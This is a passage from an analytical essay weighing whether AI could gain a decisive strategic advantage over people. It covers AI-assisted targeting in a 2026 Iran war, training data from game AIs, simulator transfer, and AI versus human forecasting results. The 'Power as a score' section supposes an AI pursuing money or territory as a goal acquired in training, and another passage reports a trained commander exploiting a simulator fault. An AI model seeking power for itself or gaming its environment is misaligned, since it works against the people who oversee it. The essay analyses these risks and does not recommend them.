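The United States wanted a South Vietnam that could survive without falling to the communists, but it fell in 1975. Better software might have corrected the inflated reports, but a program that maximized the body count would have pursued the wrong target more efficiently. American commanders seem to have known it was a poor target. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* cites a study by General Douglas Kinnard in which only 2% of them considered the body count an effective measure.

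### Counting targets in Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 is a recent parallel that involved AI. The Maven system picked out possible targets from satellite images and other data, and Anthropic's language model Claude helped planners prioritize them, according to an essay by Lindsay republished by Georgia Tech (2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

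By July, the American commander had reportedly told his superiors that the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and had effectively blockaded the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory.

Commanders may find that confusion hard to avoid, because having a targeting system leads them to want more targets. A former senior officer told Defense One (2026) that in any conflict commanders finish their prepared target list after about two weeks and then demand more. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, reports that an Air Force initiative aims for 1,000 targets an hour, which would leave less than four seconds for each decision.

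Iran changed the problem, much as Goldfarb and Lindsay had predicted an enemy would. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations discussion *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran* said that Iran gave up the conventional fight from the start and used thousands of cheap drones to wage an economic war. The drones apparently had no AI.

None of this tests whether AI can devise a good strategy. Feldstein points out that the targeting systems do not assess whether more strikes lead to success, and people chose to use them that way. Lindsay concluded in March that AI makes human judgment more important because AI systems have no preferences or values about what happens in the world.

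### Goals stated in words

A language model can start work without a numerical score. An official could ask one how to reopen a shipping route while keeping the support of the country's allies and avoiding a ground war. The model would weigh these aims against each other and suggest a plan. Models can also work out some unstated goals, as GPT-6 Astra did in ARC-AGI-3.

Goldfarb accepts much of this. In the Justified Posteriors interview *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, he says that a machine with enough data could in principle learn to predict people's judgments, and admits that he did not foresee how quickly language would become a prediction problem. But he sees limits, because there may never be enough data on some kinds of judgment, people change their minds, and many of their goals are implicit. His example is a manager at a large healthcare organization who hears from 20 or more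 sellers of AI tools each week and chooses one or two. The manager knows which decisions colleagues will give up and who has the power to resist. Goldfarb thinks AI is a long way from doing this job. Lindsay, too, told a Georgia Tech writer that he considers it an open question whether machines could take over parts of judgment.

A model can learn to predict people's judgments without learning to improve on them. AlphaZero became better than people because the results of millions of games corrected its estimates. A model that has learned how diplomats weigh an ally against a shipping route has learned from their opinions, and no final result shows whether those opinions were right. It may be more consistent than any one diplomat and better at predicting consequences. But AI's record in games gives no reason to expect it to be superhuman at choosing aims, and it is unclear what that would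 mean when the aims belong to somebody else.

The company that made a model also partly determines how the model weighs goals. Goldfarb warns organizations that when they choose a vendor, they delegate to it their understanding of what matters. Instructions had a large effect in the Diplomacy experiments, where a model that had mostly held its position began to attack after researchers rewrote its prompt.

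### Leaders without a clear objective

Human leaders also lack an agreed measure of success. O'Connor notes that shifting objectives contributed to indecisive American results in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, despite overwhelming firepower. Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves blame Russia's intelligence failures in Ukraine in 2022 more on the insularity of its leaders than on poor data. If people handle unclear aims badly, the lack of a clear measure doesn't necessarily give them an advantage over AI.

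However, some of the evidence for human weakness is about abilities other than choosing goals. Friedman's study of about 2,000 national security officials found their intuitions "overwhelmingly overconfident", but overconfidence is a fault in prediction. Writers in War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, doubted in 2026 that human decision-making is inherently superior. They warned that adding people to very fast targeting systems could make the systems worse, but in targeting someone has usually set the objective already.

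This evidence counts against the "human advantage" in Goldfarb and Lindsay's table, but does not show that machines have an advantage. People still have the authority to revise their own aims. A government can decide that a ceasefire is good enough, whereas an AI adviser can only recommend accepting it.

### Power as a score

Money, territory and computing capacity are useful for almost any further purpose, and an AI that sought one of them could measure at any moment how much it had. The aim would have to be chosen only once, either by a person who told the AI to maximise profit or by the AI itself, acting on a goal it had acquired in training.

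The body count is not a counterexample to this reply. It failed because it was a substitute for a political aim, whereas money is the aim itself if it is the AI's only goal. But how much money the AI has now can still be a poor guide to how much it will have later.

A hypothetical country has 30% of the military strength in its region, and its five neighbours have 14% each. If it conquers one neighbour and takes over its forces, its share rises to 44%. On the day of the conquest, that score is the same whether the other four will stay divided or form an alliance. If they stay divided, the country can continue its conquests, but if they form an alliance, they have 56% and may take everything back.

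A program that tried to maximise its share each month would attack. One that cared only about its share in 20 years would have a reason to keep its neighbours' trust, even if it placed no value on trust for its own sake, just as AlphaZero keeps or gives up a queen only to win. An AI could therefore still use power as its score, and account for the loss of allies, legitimacy and later options, if it counted power over a long enough period. But it would no longer get the quick and frequent scores that made counting power attractive. OpenAI's engineers could reward their Dota 2 program for gold and kills because thousands of finished games showed whether these led to wins. A ruler who gains a province has no similar set of results to check whether the gain helps, and may wait 20 years for a single one.

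A language model told to gain territory without alarming the neighbours at least has the trade-off stated in its instructions. It must still estimate how much alarm would unite them, and human leaders have often got such estimates wrong. In December 1916, the head of Germany's naval staff calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within five months. German submarines sank more than 800,000 tons the following April, but the United States entered the war that same month, partly because of the campaign. To avoid this mistake, an AI would have needed to predict the American response well, which it could not have learned to do from the tonnage figures.

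## Cheap simulation and the scarcity of real conflicts

A third objection to premise 3 is that the methods that won at games need an enormous amount of practice, while real conflicts are few, destructive and impossible to repeat. This would be a problem even if somebody could list every move in a conflict and everyone agreed on a score. A chess program can play on from a move it is considering a thousand times and count how often it wins, but the German naval staff in early 1917 could not fight the submarine campaign a thousand times and count how often the United States joined the war.

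### How much practice the programs had

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that the chess version of AlphaZero trained on 44 million games in nine hours. Working in parallel, 5,000 of Google's specialised chips produced about 1,360 games a second. Someone who played ten games a day for forty years would finish about 146,000, so the program played as many games as about 300 such people.

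For longer games, developers often measure practice in years. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes 180 days of training for OpenAI Five, spread over ten months. OpenAI put the total at about 45,000 years of play, or roughly 530 million games at 45 minutes each. According to the hardware site bit-tech, DeepMind said that each agent in AlphaStar's first league had up to 200 years of practice. The later version that reached the top 0.2% of players trained for 44 days instead of 14.

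DeepNash played the most training games. DeepMind's *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists its training settings as 7.21 million steps of 768 games each. That comes to about 5.5 billion games, 34 times as many as Ataraxos used.

| System | Game | Practice | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Chess | 44 million games | 9 hours |
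| AlphaZero | Shogi | 24 million games | 12 hours |
| AlphaZero | Go | 21 million games | 34 hours |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | About 45,000 years, or 530 million games | 180 days |
| AlphaStar, first league | StarCraft II | Up to 200 years per agent, or 10 million games | 14 days |
| DeepNash | Stratego | About 5.5 billion games | 2 to 3 months, as one of its developers recalls |
| Ataraxos | Stratego | 163 million games | 1 week |

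The record of real conflicts is tiny by comparison. The Correlates of War project, a standard source in political science, lists 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007. Only one of them, the Kargil War of 1999 between India and Pakistan, was between two nuclear-armed states. A similar project on international crises lists roughly 500 since 1918. Company takeovers are much more common, but most are friendly, and hostile bids for very large firms are rare.

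Nobody can go back to an earlier point in any of these conflicts either. Barak and Edelman give the ability to go back as one reason for AlphaZero's success, since a program can try a move, see what follows, then return to the same position and try another. Sokota and colleagues' simulator for Ataraxos can restart from any mid-game position, which the program's search before each move requires. Historians still argue about whether a milder Austrian ultimatum to Serbia would have prevented war in 1914, and no one can return to that July to test it.

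The amount of practice a program needs can fall, however. Ataraxos used far fewer games than DeepNash and was probably the stronger player. Four more reductions by the same factor would cut Ataraxos's 163 million games to about 120, close to the number of wars on the list. But all of those games would have the same board, pieces and rules. The 95 wars range from ones fought with cavalry to ones fought with cruise missiles, so a program could not treat them as 95 attempts at the same problem.

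### Why long plans are hard to learn

Barak and Edelman argue that reinforcement learning has particular trouble with long plans. Suppose a program chooses a sequence of actions and is scored only at the end. If every step carries some risk of an irrecoverable dead end, the chance of reaching the end shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Until the program succeeds at least once, it gets no feedback on which actions were worth repeating.

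Their essay gives no numbers, but if, for example, each step had a 95% chance of avoiding a dead end, the chance of completing *n* steps would be 0.95 to the power *n*.

| Steps in the plan | One success in about | Successes expected in 163 million tries | Successes expected in 30 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 tries | 12.5 million | 2.3 |
| 100 | 170 tries | 965,000 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 28,500 tries | 5,700 | 0.001 |
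| 400 | 814 million tries | 0.2 | Practically none |

If a plan has 200 steps, a program that could practise it 163 million times, as much as Ataraxos practised, would have about 5,700 successes to learn from. Thirty real-world attempts would have about a one in 950 chance of producing even one success. Simulation helps only up to a point, because with a 400-step plan, all 163 million tries would probably fail.

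These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the program acts at random and never improves. Small improvements in judgement at each step matter a great deal over a long plan. If anything raises the program's chance of surviving each step from 95% to 99%, a 200-step plan succeeds about once in seven or eight tries, and 30 attempts would produce about four successes.

The calculation also assumes that the program gets no feedback until the end of the plan. If it gets a score after every 20 steps, it will reach the first score 36% of the time and can start learning almost at once. OpenAI Five needed intermediate feedback of this kind. A game of Dota 2 takes about 20,000 steps, so under the assumptions in the table, the number of tries needed for one success would have 446 digits. Berner and colleagues report that rewards for intermediate gains were important for successful training. The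 team chose these rewards at the start of the project, based on its members' knowledge of the game.

Self-play provides another signal, which the exponential argument leaves out. In a two-player game, a dead end for one side is usually a win for the other, so a game between two very weak players still produces a winner to learn from. The argument therefore applies better to a project that either works or fails, such as secretly building up a company, than to a symmetrical contest.

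But self-play can also have trouble finding new strategies. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues give the example of a program that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, it will do worse, so it will learn to avoid aircraft. It would discover that they are useful only if it happened to carry out a precise sequence of instructions over thousands of steps.

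DeepMind got around this by giving its program prior knowledge, which the calculation assumes the program does not have. AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games, and further training penalised it for straying too far from them. In a smaller experiment on one map, DeepMind removed the human data and trained a program by self-play alone. It was rated 149, compared with 1,540 for the version that used all the human data and 418 for the game's own "very easy" computer opponent.

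### From simulators to real aircraft

A program that has practised only in a simulator can sometimes perform well outside it, and drone racing is one of the clearest examples. In 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Intel described a racing drone called Swift in *Nature*. Pilots in this sport steer a drone through a series of gates at high speed, wearing goggles that show its camera view. Swift used its own camera, motion sensors and an onboard computer.

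The drone's neural network learned to steer by reinforcement learning in a simulator. This training took about 100 million simulated steps and less than an hour on one workstation. The researchers then flew the real drone and measured how its movements and its estimates of its own position differed from those in the simulator. They added these differences to the simulator and trained the network further.

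Swift raced three human champions in three-lap races on a track with seven gates, which the pilots had a week to practise on. Swift won 15 of the 25 races, including at least half of those against each pilot, and its fastest race was about half a second quicker than the best human one. If each race were a coin toss, Swift would win 15 or more about one time in five, so the score alone is weak evidence that Swift was better, though its faster time strengthens the case. The pilots, however, could carry on after a minor crash and cope with changes in lighting that might have confused Swift.

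Those races took place on a track the researchers had built. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology won a knockout tournament against human pilots in Abu Dhabi, on a track it had not been designed around. Its opponents included three former Drone Champions League world champions. The drone used a single forward-facing camera and reached nearly 96 kilometres an hour.

Air combat took longer to move out of the simulator. In 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight trials, in which programs from eight companies flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other. The winner, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0 (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021, *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*). The pilot flew in virtual reality, both sides had only guns, and the program received the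 other aircraft's exact position. It also made head-on gun attacks, which Air Force pilots are not allowed to practise because of the risk of collision.

DARPA then moved to the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software could fly it. Programs trained by machine learning first controlled it in December 2022. Over 21 test flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of its software. In September 2023 the X-62A flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, at distances down to about 600 metres. Safety pilots were on board, but according to DARPA they never had to take over during the dogfights. The flights are good evidence that a program can manoeuvre a real fighter close to another one. They do not show that it fights better than a person, because DARPA did not say which side won.

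### Why these skills transferred

Engineers already understand most of the physics of flight, and they can measure their simulator's errors. Kaufmann and colleagues did this with a small amount of real flying. A three-lap drone race lasts less than 20 seconds, so the team could try again soon after a failure. The first drone through the last gate wins, and a crash does far less damage than a military defeat.

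The opponent's behaviour also mattered less than it does in most conflicts. Swift did not know whether it was ahead or behind, and tried to fly the track as fast as possible. Human pilots with a comfortable lead could slow down and avoid risks. The races therefore tested control much more than strategy, and winning them is poor evidence of strategic advantage in the real world.

A dogfight depends on the opponent, but physics rules out most of what an enemy aircraft might otherwise do. The people who decide how to use the aircraft are much harder to simulate.

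### Simulated battles

Goecks and colleagues, at the US Army Research Laboratory, tried to train an "artificial commander" for ground battles. In their TigerClaw scenario, a blue force had to cross a dry riverbed with only a few crossing points, destroy a red force and take certain positions. They ran it first in an adapted version of StarCraft II.

The researchers redrew the map to resemble a real desert area and turned the game's units into military ones. A siege tank stood for armour and a fictional aircraft called a Banshee for aviation. They took weapon ranges from public information but estimated how much damage each unit could do and withstand, choosing values to make the battle challenging for both sides. The program gained 10 points for crossing the riverbed or destroying a red unit, and lost 10 for retreating or losing a blue one. The red force either followed a script or attacked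 under the control of StarCraft's built-in program.

After 8,000 simulated battles, the program scored slightly better than a person and lost fewer units, but the person played only ten battles, so this is weak evidence. In an early experiment, the program also exploited a fault in the simulation that let its armoured vehicles cross terrain meant to be impassable. Goecks and colleagues point out that researchers often notice such tricks only when they study a program's behaviour after training. If a commander relied on such a plan in a real battle, the fault would become clear when the vehicles got stuck.

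They then tried the same scenario in OpSim, a simulator built for military planning. The program trained on 212,000 battles in 44 hours. Each mission would take eight hours in real time, so this is about 190 years of fighting. The program lost an average of 0.4 units per battle and destroyed 8.4 red units. A commander that followed rules written by military experts lost about 4 and destroyed 5.4. The program had learned to fight only with its most lethal units, the armour and infantry companies with Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles, and to keep its more vulnerable units away from the enemy. That may be good tactics, or it may work only because of how OpSim rates those vehicles against the enemy's weapons. A field exercise might have shown which is true, but Goecks and colleagues did not test the program in one.

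A war simulator, unlike a flight simulator, needs assumptions about how an enemy will behave. Suppose the designers assume that enemy soldiers retreat from a position after losing 30% of their number. If the two sides start with equal forces and the attacker loses one soldier for every two defenders, the attacker loses 15% of its force taking the position. If the real enemy holds on until it has lost 60%, the attacker loses 30%. A program trained on a million of these simulated battles will learn very precisely how to beat the first kind of enemy, but training on another million will give it no evidence about which kind it will face.

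Self-play avoids some of this guesswork, because the enemy can learn too. It avoids nearly all of the guesswork in two-player zero-sum games, where an equilibrium strategy works against any opponent. But a simulated enemy can do only what the designers allow. OpSim gave each unit 12 actions, such as moving, firing and calling for support. None lets a soldier desert or a government offer a truce, and a war in which both sides can gain from a truce is not zero-sum.

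Designers can also vary their assumptions during training. If the breaking point varies between 10% and 90% from one battle to the next, the program may learn to test how firmly an enemy is holding before it commits its whole force. OpenAI similarly varied the heroes and equipment in OpenAI Five's practice games. Such variation makes a program less dependent on any one guess, but it prepares the program only for the kinds of variation the designers thought of.

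Simulators also have to keep up with changes in the world. Goecks and colleagues describe several earlier planning tools that the American military funded from the 1990s onwards. These produced good results once specialists had described a problem precisely, but each new weapon or tactic required long and expensive work by hand. OpenAI had a similar difficulty when Dota 2 changed. Berner and colleagues kept the trained network and adapted it more than 20 times, and one of these changes came eight days before the match against the world champions. They could do this because each new version of the game was also an exact simulator of itself. A military has no exact simulator to train in when an enemy brings a new kind of drone to a battlefield.

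Attacks on computer networks are much easier to simulate than battles, because an attacker can often install the same programs as the target, practise on the copy and restart it after each failure. The shortage of real cases is therefore a much weaker objection there, except where success depends on how the people who run the network react.

### Learning from written records

AlphaStar's use of recorded games suggests a reply to the whole objection. A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, including histories, memoirs, court cases, business reports and people's accounts of their own negotiations. Ninety-five wars contain many thousands of decisions, and an account of a war often explains what each side knew, what it considered and why it acted as it did, as well as who won.

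Pretraining also avoids the problem of long plans, because the model gets a score after every word. Barak and Edelman expect powerful systems to learn from short-term tasks like this, even if people later use them for long ones. They estimate that an average worker reads or hears about 2 million tokens (words or parts of words) in a year. At that rate, a trillion tokens of training text would take 500,000 years to read. Their essay gives 5 million years, apparently by mistake.

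There is good evidence that records can replace a lot of practice. AlphaStar learned to play better than 84% of ranked human players from imitating human games, before any reinforcement learning. Cicero learned how people keep and break promises in Diplomacy from an archive of human games. A language model trained on accounts of hundreds of sieges would not need trial and error to learn that defenders sometimes set fire to ships.

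However, AlphaStar rose from 84% to 99.8% by training against other programs, which required a simulator. Vinyals and colleagues needed the human games to find good strategies and the league to improve on them. Pretraining on human affairs resembles learning from the human games. It could plausibly produce an adviser as good as many human experts, and broader than any single one, but the results from games give little reason to expect more without a substitute for the league.

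Written records are a poor substitute for that second stage because they describe only what happened after the choices people made. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the missile sites, but he chose a naval blockade. A model can read everything written about the blockade without learning what an attack would have led to. The participants' views are not a safe guide either, because the Americans learned only decades later that Soviet troops on the island had tactical nuclear weapons to use against an invasion.

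A language model could try to fill this gap by playing the enemy in a simulation. Barak and Edelman think such models could help leaders by realistically simulating what their decisions might lead to. A model trained on a great deal of text about how governments behave might well make a better opponent than a script. Its moves would still be guesses about what the enemy would do, and anyone checking their accuracy would have to use the same few real crises, most of which were probably in the model's training data.

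People have to learn from that short list too. Napoleon fought about 60 battles, far more than most generals, and also learned much from reading about earlier campaigns. The scarcity of real conflicts removes one advantage machines had in chess, where AlphaZero could get more practice in a morning than a grandmaster gets in a lifetime, but it doesn't prove that people would plan better than machines.

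## How much better strategy is worth against chance and superior resources

Premise 4 holds that superior strategic ability would give a large advantage, even over people who use every tool they have. Skill doesn't give that advantage in every game. The best noughts-and-crosses player cannot beat a careful child, because correct play by both sides always ends in a draw. If real conflicts were like that, planning better than people would hardly help a machine. The premise would also fail if chance mattered far more than the difference in skill, and it could fail if the side that planned worse had enough extra soldiers, money or computers, including AI systems of its own.

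### Diminishing returns over long horizons

Barak and Edelman argue that extra intelligence brings "diminishing returns" when a plan has to work over years and depends on many people. They compare this with weather forecasting. Advanced models beat simple ones by a wide margin over a few days, but their lead shrinks in longer forecasts, until neither does better than a rough baseline such as the seasonal average. They expect economies, firms and countries to behave the same way.

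Barak and Edelman also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records of prediction. Tetlock advises forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer or that nobody can answer, and to work on the ones in between. Barak and Edelman think AI will have its greatest advantage in that middle range, so they expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

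Barak and Edelman compare an AI adviser with an AI chief executive. The adviser simulates the effects of a decision and justifies its advice in terms that a human leader can check, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The chief executive would follow a long-term strategy that had no short justification, much as the only full explanation of a queen sacrifice in chess may be an enormous tree of moves and replies. A board of directors would have to trust such a plan for years before seeing any benefit. Barak and Edelman doubt that boards would do so, and they also doubt that such plans would be worth much, since every branch of the plan would depend on events that nobody can predict.

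Their evidence about human leaders comes from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, who matched young men's results on Swedish army tests to the men's later occupations.

| Occupation | Average test score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
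| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of the population in that ability, about three standard deviations above the mean. Actual leaders' test scores are far lower. Large firms pay their chief executives three times what doctors earn, although doctors score higher.

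This is weak evidence about AI. Voters and boards do not choose leaders by test score, so the people in the table may not be those who would do these jobs best. Barak and Edelman reply that firms paying such salaries would have hired cleverer people if it helped. But the heads of large firms score higher than the heads of small ones, as one would expect if ability mattered more in bigger jobs. All the groups also lie within one standard deviation of each other. A machine might exceed the best of them by far more, and the table can't show what that would be worth.

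The weather comparison also has a weakness. A captain crossing an ocean cannot know the weather on the day of arrival, but a good three-day forecast every morning will still make the voyage safer and faster. A strategist can likewise revise a plan as events unfold. Chaos is a strong objection to plans that depend on a long chain of exact predictions, but an advantage can also come from many good short-term decisions, which chaos undermines less.

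People also differ in how far ahead they can forecast. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. Skill therefore let them forecast five times as far ahead, though still less than a year.

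### The claim that people are near the limit

In their 2025 essay on AI as "normal technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that human limits matter as much as they do in chess in only a few real tasks. They argued that many others have a high "irreducible error", the error no forecaster could remove because the outcome is partly chance, and that people are already close to that limit. They made the testable prediction that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

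In his slides on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates three limits on human ability. Chess players are limited by how much they can compute, and medical researchers by what nobody yet knows. Writing has limits that apply to anyone who does it. Faster thinking helps with the limit on computation, but much less with the other two.

A small calculation shows what irreducible error looks like. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster faces many events that each have a 70% chance of happening. One who always says 70% is off by 0.3 when the event happens and by 0.7 when it doesn't:

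0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

No forecast gives a better average than this. A forecaster who always says 60% averages 0.7 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.22, only 0.01 worse than the perfect forecaster, so 95% of that error was unavoidable. In general, if the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². No forecaster can reduce the first term, and the second is small unless the forecast is badly wrong.

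A difference of 0.01 can still matter a lot. If a betting market put the chance of an event at 60% and someone knew it was 70%, they could pay 60 cents for a contract worth 70 cents on average, a return of about 17%.

The "true chance" also isn't fixed. Half of those events might have a 60% chance and half an 80% chance, with no existing forecaster able to tell them apart. A forecaster who could would score 0.20 on average, below the supposed limit of 0.21. Because the limit depends on what a forecaster knows and understands, the best people's scores don't show where it is, and the practical test is whether somebody else can beat them.

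### AI forecasters against people in 2026

Until recently, the best human forecasters were clearly ahead of language models. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model in October 2025 had a Brier score of 0.101 on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters scored 0.081 (lower is better), according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*. Several models had overtaken the typical member of the public by October 2025.

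The forecasting website Metaculus has tested forecasting programs, or bots, directly against a human team. From January to April 2026 it ran a tournament for 173 bots and gave 99 of the questions to ten of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots had only the last hour and a half and could not see what the Pros had predicted. Metaculus combined the forecasts of the ten bots that did best on other questions into a single forecast, and combined the Pros' forecasts into another.

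Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports the bot team's average score against the Pros. The score on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros'. An average of −20 means the Pros typically gave the actual outcome about 1.22 times the probability the bots did, such as 61% where the bots gave 50%.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
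|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

In the latest season, the Pros' lead over the bots was so small that it could easily have been luck. The estimated lead amounts to putting about 1% more probability on the actual outcome. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. Individually, people still had the advantage. Metaculus reports that nine of the ten Pros finished above every individual bot. Combining forecasts helped the bots a good deal, but adding weaker bots beyond the best ten made the combined forecast worse.

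A human won the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to anyone, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In July, Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that Metaculus users gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. In September, bots took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. According to the Hindustan Times, the developer of the winning bot had spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. The cup's human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and its questions reach only about four months ahead.

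The evidence about the crowd is less direct. Metaculus combines all its users' forecasts into a "community prediction", which has ranked among the site's top ten forecasters in every two-year period since 2016. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models would pass this prediction by April and the Pros by mid-2027. In a later post, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander puts the crowd at 25 on a rough scale of forecasting skill, the best specialised AI at 30 and professional forecasters at 35. By his estimate, AI is now modestly ahead of the crowd, but these numbers rest partly on extrapolation and guesswork.

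In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of these systems came from Cassi AI, a forecasting company. If that system were as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. On questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events, it ranked above the median superforecaster, which no AI had done before. The superforecasters still ranked first overall that month, according to the AI company Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*.

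Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the word "parity". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest, but its objections are substantial. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the institute has to adjust statistically because newer systems answer different questions. The superforecasters also rarely updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although experiments have shown that teams do better. The institute acknowledges that its human data is old and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

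Good Judgment also suspects that some systems mostly repeat market prices. ForecastBench gives entrants the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due, and one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The Copier Line*, an analysis from August, compared the entrants with a program that just copies the price. The evidence of beating that program was strongest for Cassi's system (*p* = 0.004) and the superforecasters (*p* = 0.017). At least one AI system therefore seems to add information beyond the market price.

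General models without special forecasting software did no better than the betting market at predicting the 2026 football World Cup. Guo (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four leading models search for news and predict all 104 matches. They picked the same favourite in 92% of matches, and none had a better Brier score than the market. Their returns on imaginary bets ranged from an 18% loss to a 10% gain, but with so few matches this may be luck.

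Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since no result shows AI clearly beating a trained human team. The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes their predictions on forecasting and persuasion as falsified or soon to be, and for forecasting "soon to be" is more defensible. But the speed of the change counts against the idea behind the prediction. In under a year, the bot team erased nearly all of the human lead, which people could once have taken for a sign of special judgment.

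A forecaster who changed his mind and now works with Preseen writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. It can therefore base a forecast on historical records where a person has to rely on intuition. He adds that AI forecasters can be overconfident and that they still fail to read some web pages. The problem with web pages should be easy to fix, which suggests that AI forecasters have not yet reached their limit.

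### Forecasting the effects of a choice

To choose between a blockade and an air strike, a government has to forecast what would follow from each. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* accepts that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary questions about what will happen, but lists these conditional forecasts among the abilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander talked to thought that AI was still behind the top superforecasters at conditional forecasting.

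Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a decision-maker, who needs to know what the decision itself would cause. If voters tend to change the government during a recession, a forecast of the economy after a change of government will be gloomy, whether or not the new government does any harm.

The institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilization, to study the difference. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and replay from there many times to see its effects, which they could not do with a real war or election. Real events are harder to forecast, but Alexander thinks the results may still show how much worse AI does on causal questions than on ordinary ones.

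### How much better a forecaster could be

A 2010 study that Daniel Reeves co-wrote supports the view that there is little room for better forecasting. It found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% for American football games and 6% for films' box-office takings. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* argues that sport is a misleading example, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was only 0.04 better than that of a forecaster who always says 50%. On Metaculus, where many questions concern politics, the Pros' score is 0.13 better than that baseline.

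Alexander then estimates how good the best possible forecaster might be by assuming that it would improve on people as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before. He takes the case of an event that a market puts at 50% and that later happens. If the improvement equals that of prediction markets over simple statistical models, the best possible forecaster would give the event a 54% chance on average. If it equals the lead of Samotsvety, a celebrated forecasting team, over ordinary superforecasters, the figure is 56%. If it equals the lead of the best chess engines over the best people, the figure is 62%. He is about 70% confident that AI will go well beyond human level, but says that his conversions are rough and that AI helped with some of them.

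*Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that an AI forecaster could improve on a busy prediction market's Brier score by only about 0.01 to 0.03. For well-calibrated forecasts around 50%, the average probability given to the actual outcome rises by twice the improvement in the score. It would therefore rise from 50% to between 52% and 56%, which overlaps with the lower part of Alexander's range.

### Small advantages and repeated contests

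A small advantage makes little difference in a single contest. Someone with a 52% chance of winning a battle still has a 48% chance of losing it. But the more independent battles they fight at those odds, the more likely they are to win more than half.

| Number of independent contests | Chance of winning more than half, at 52% each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 100 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 89% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% |

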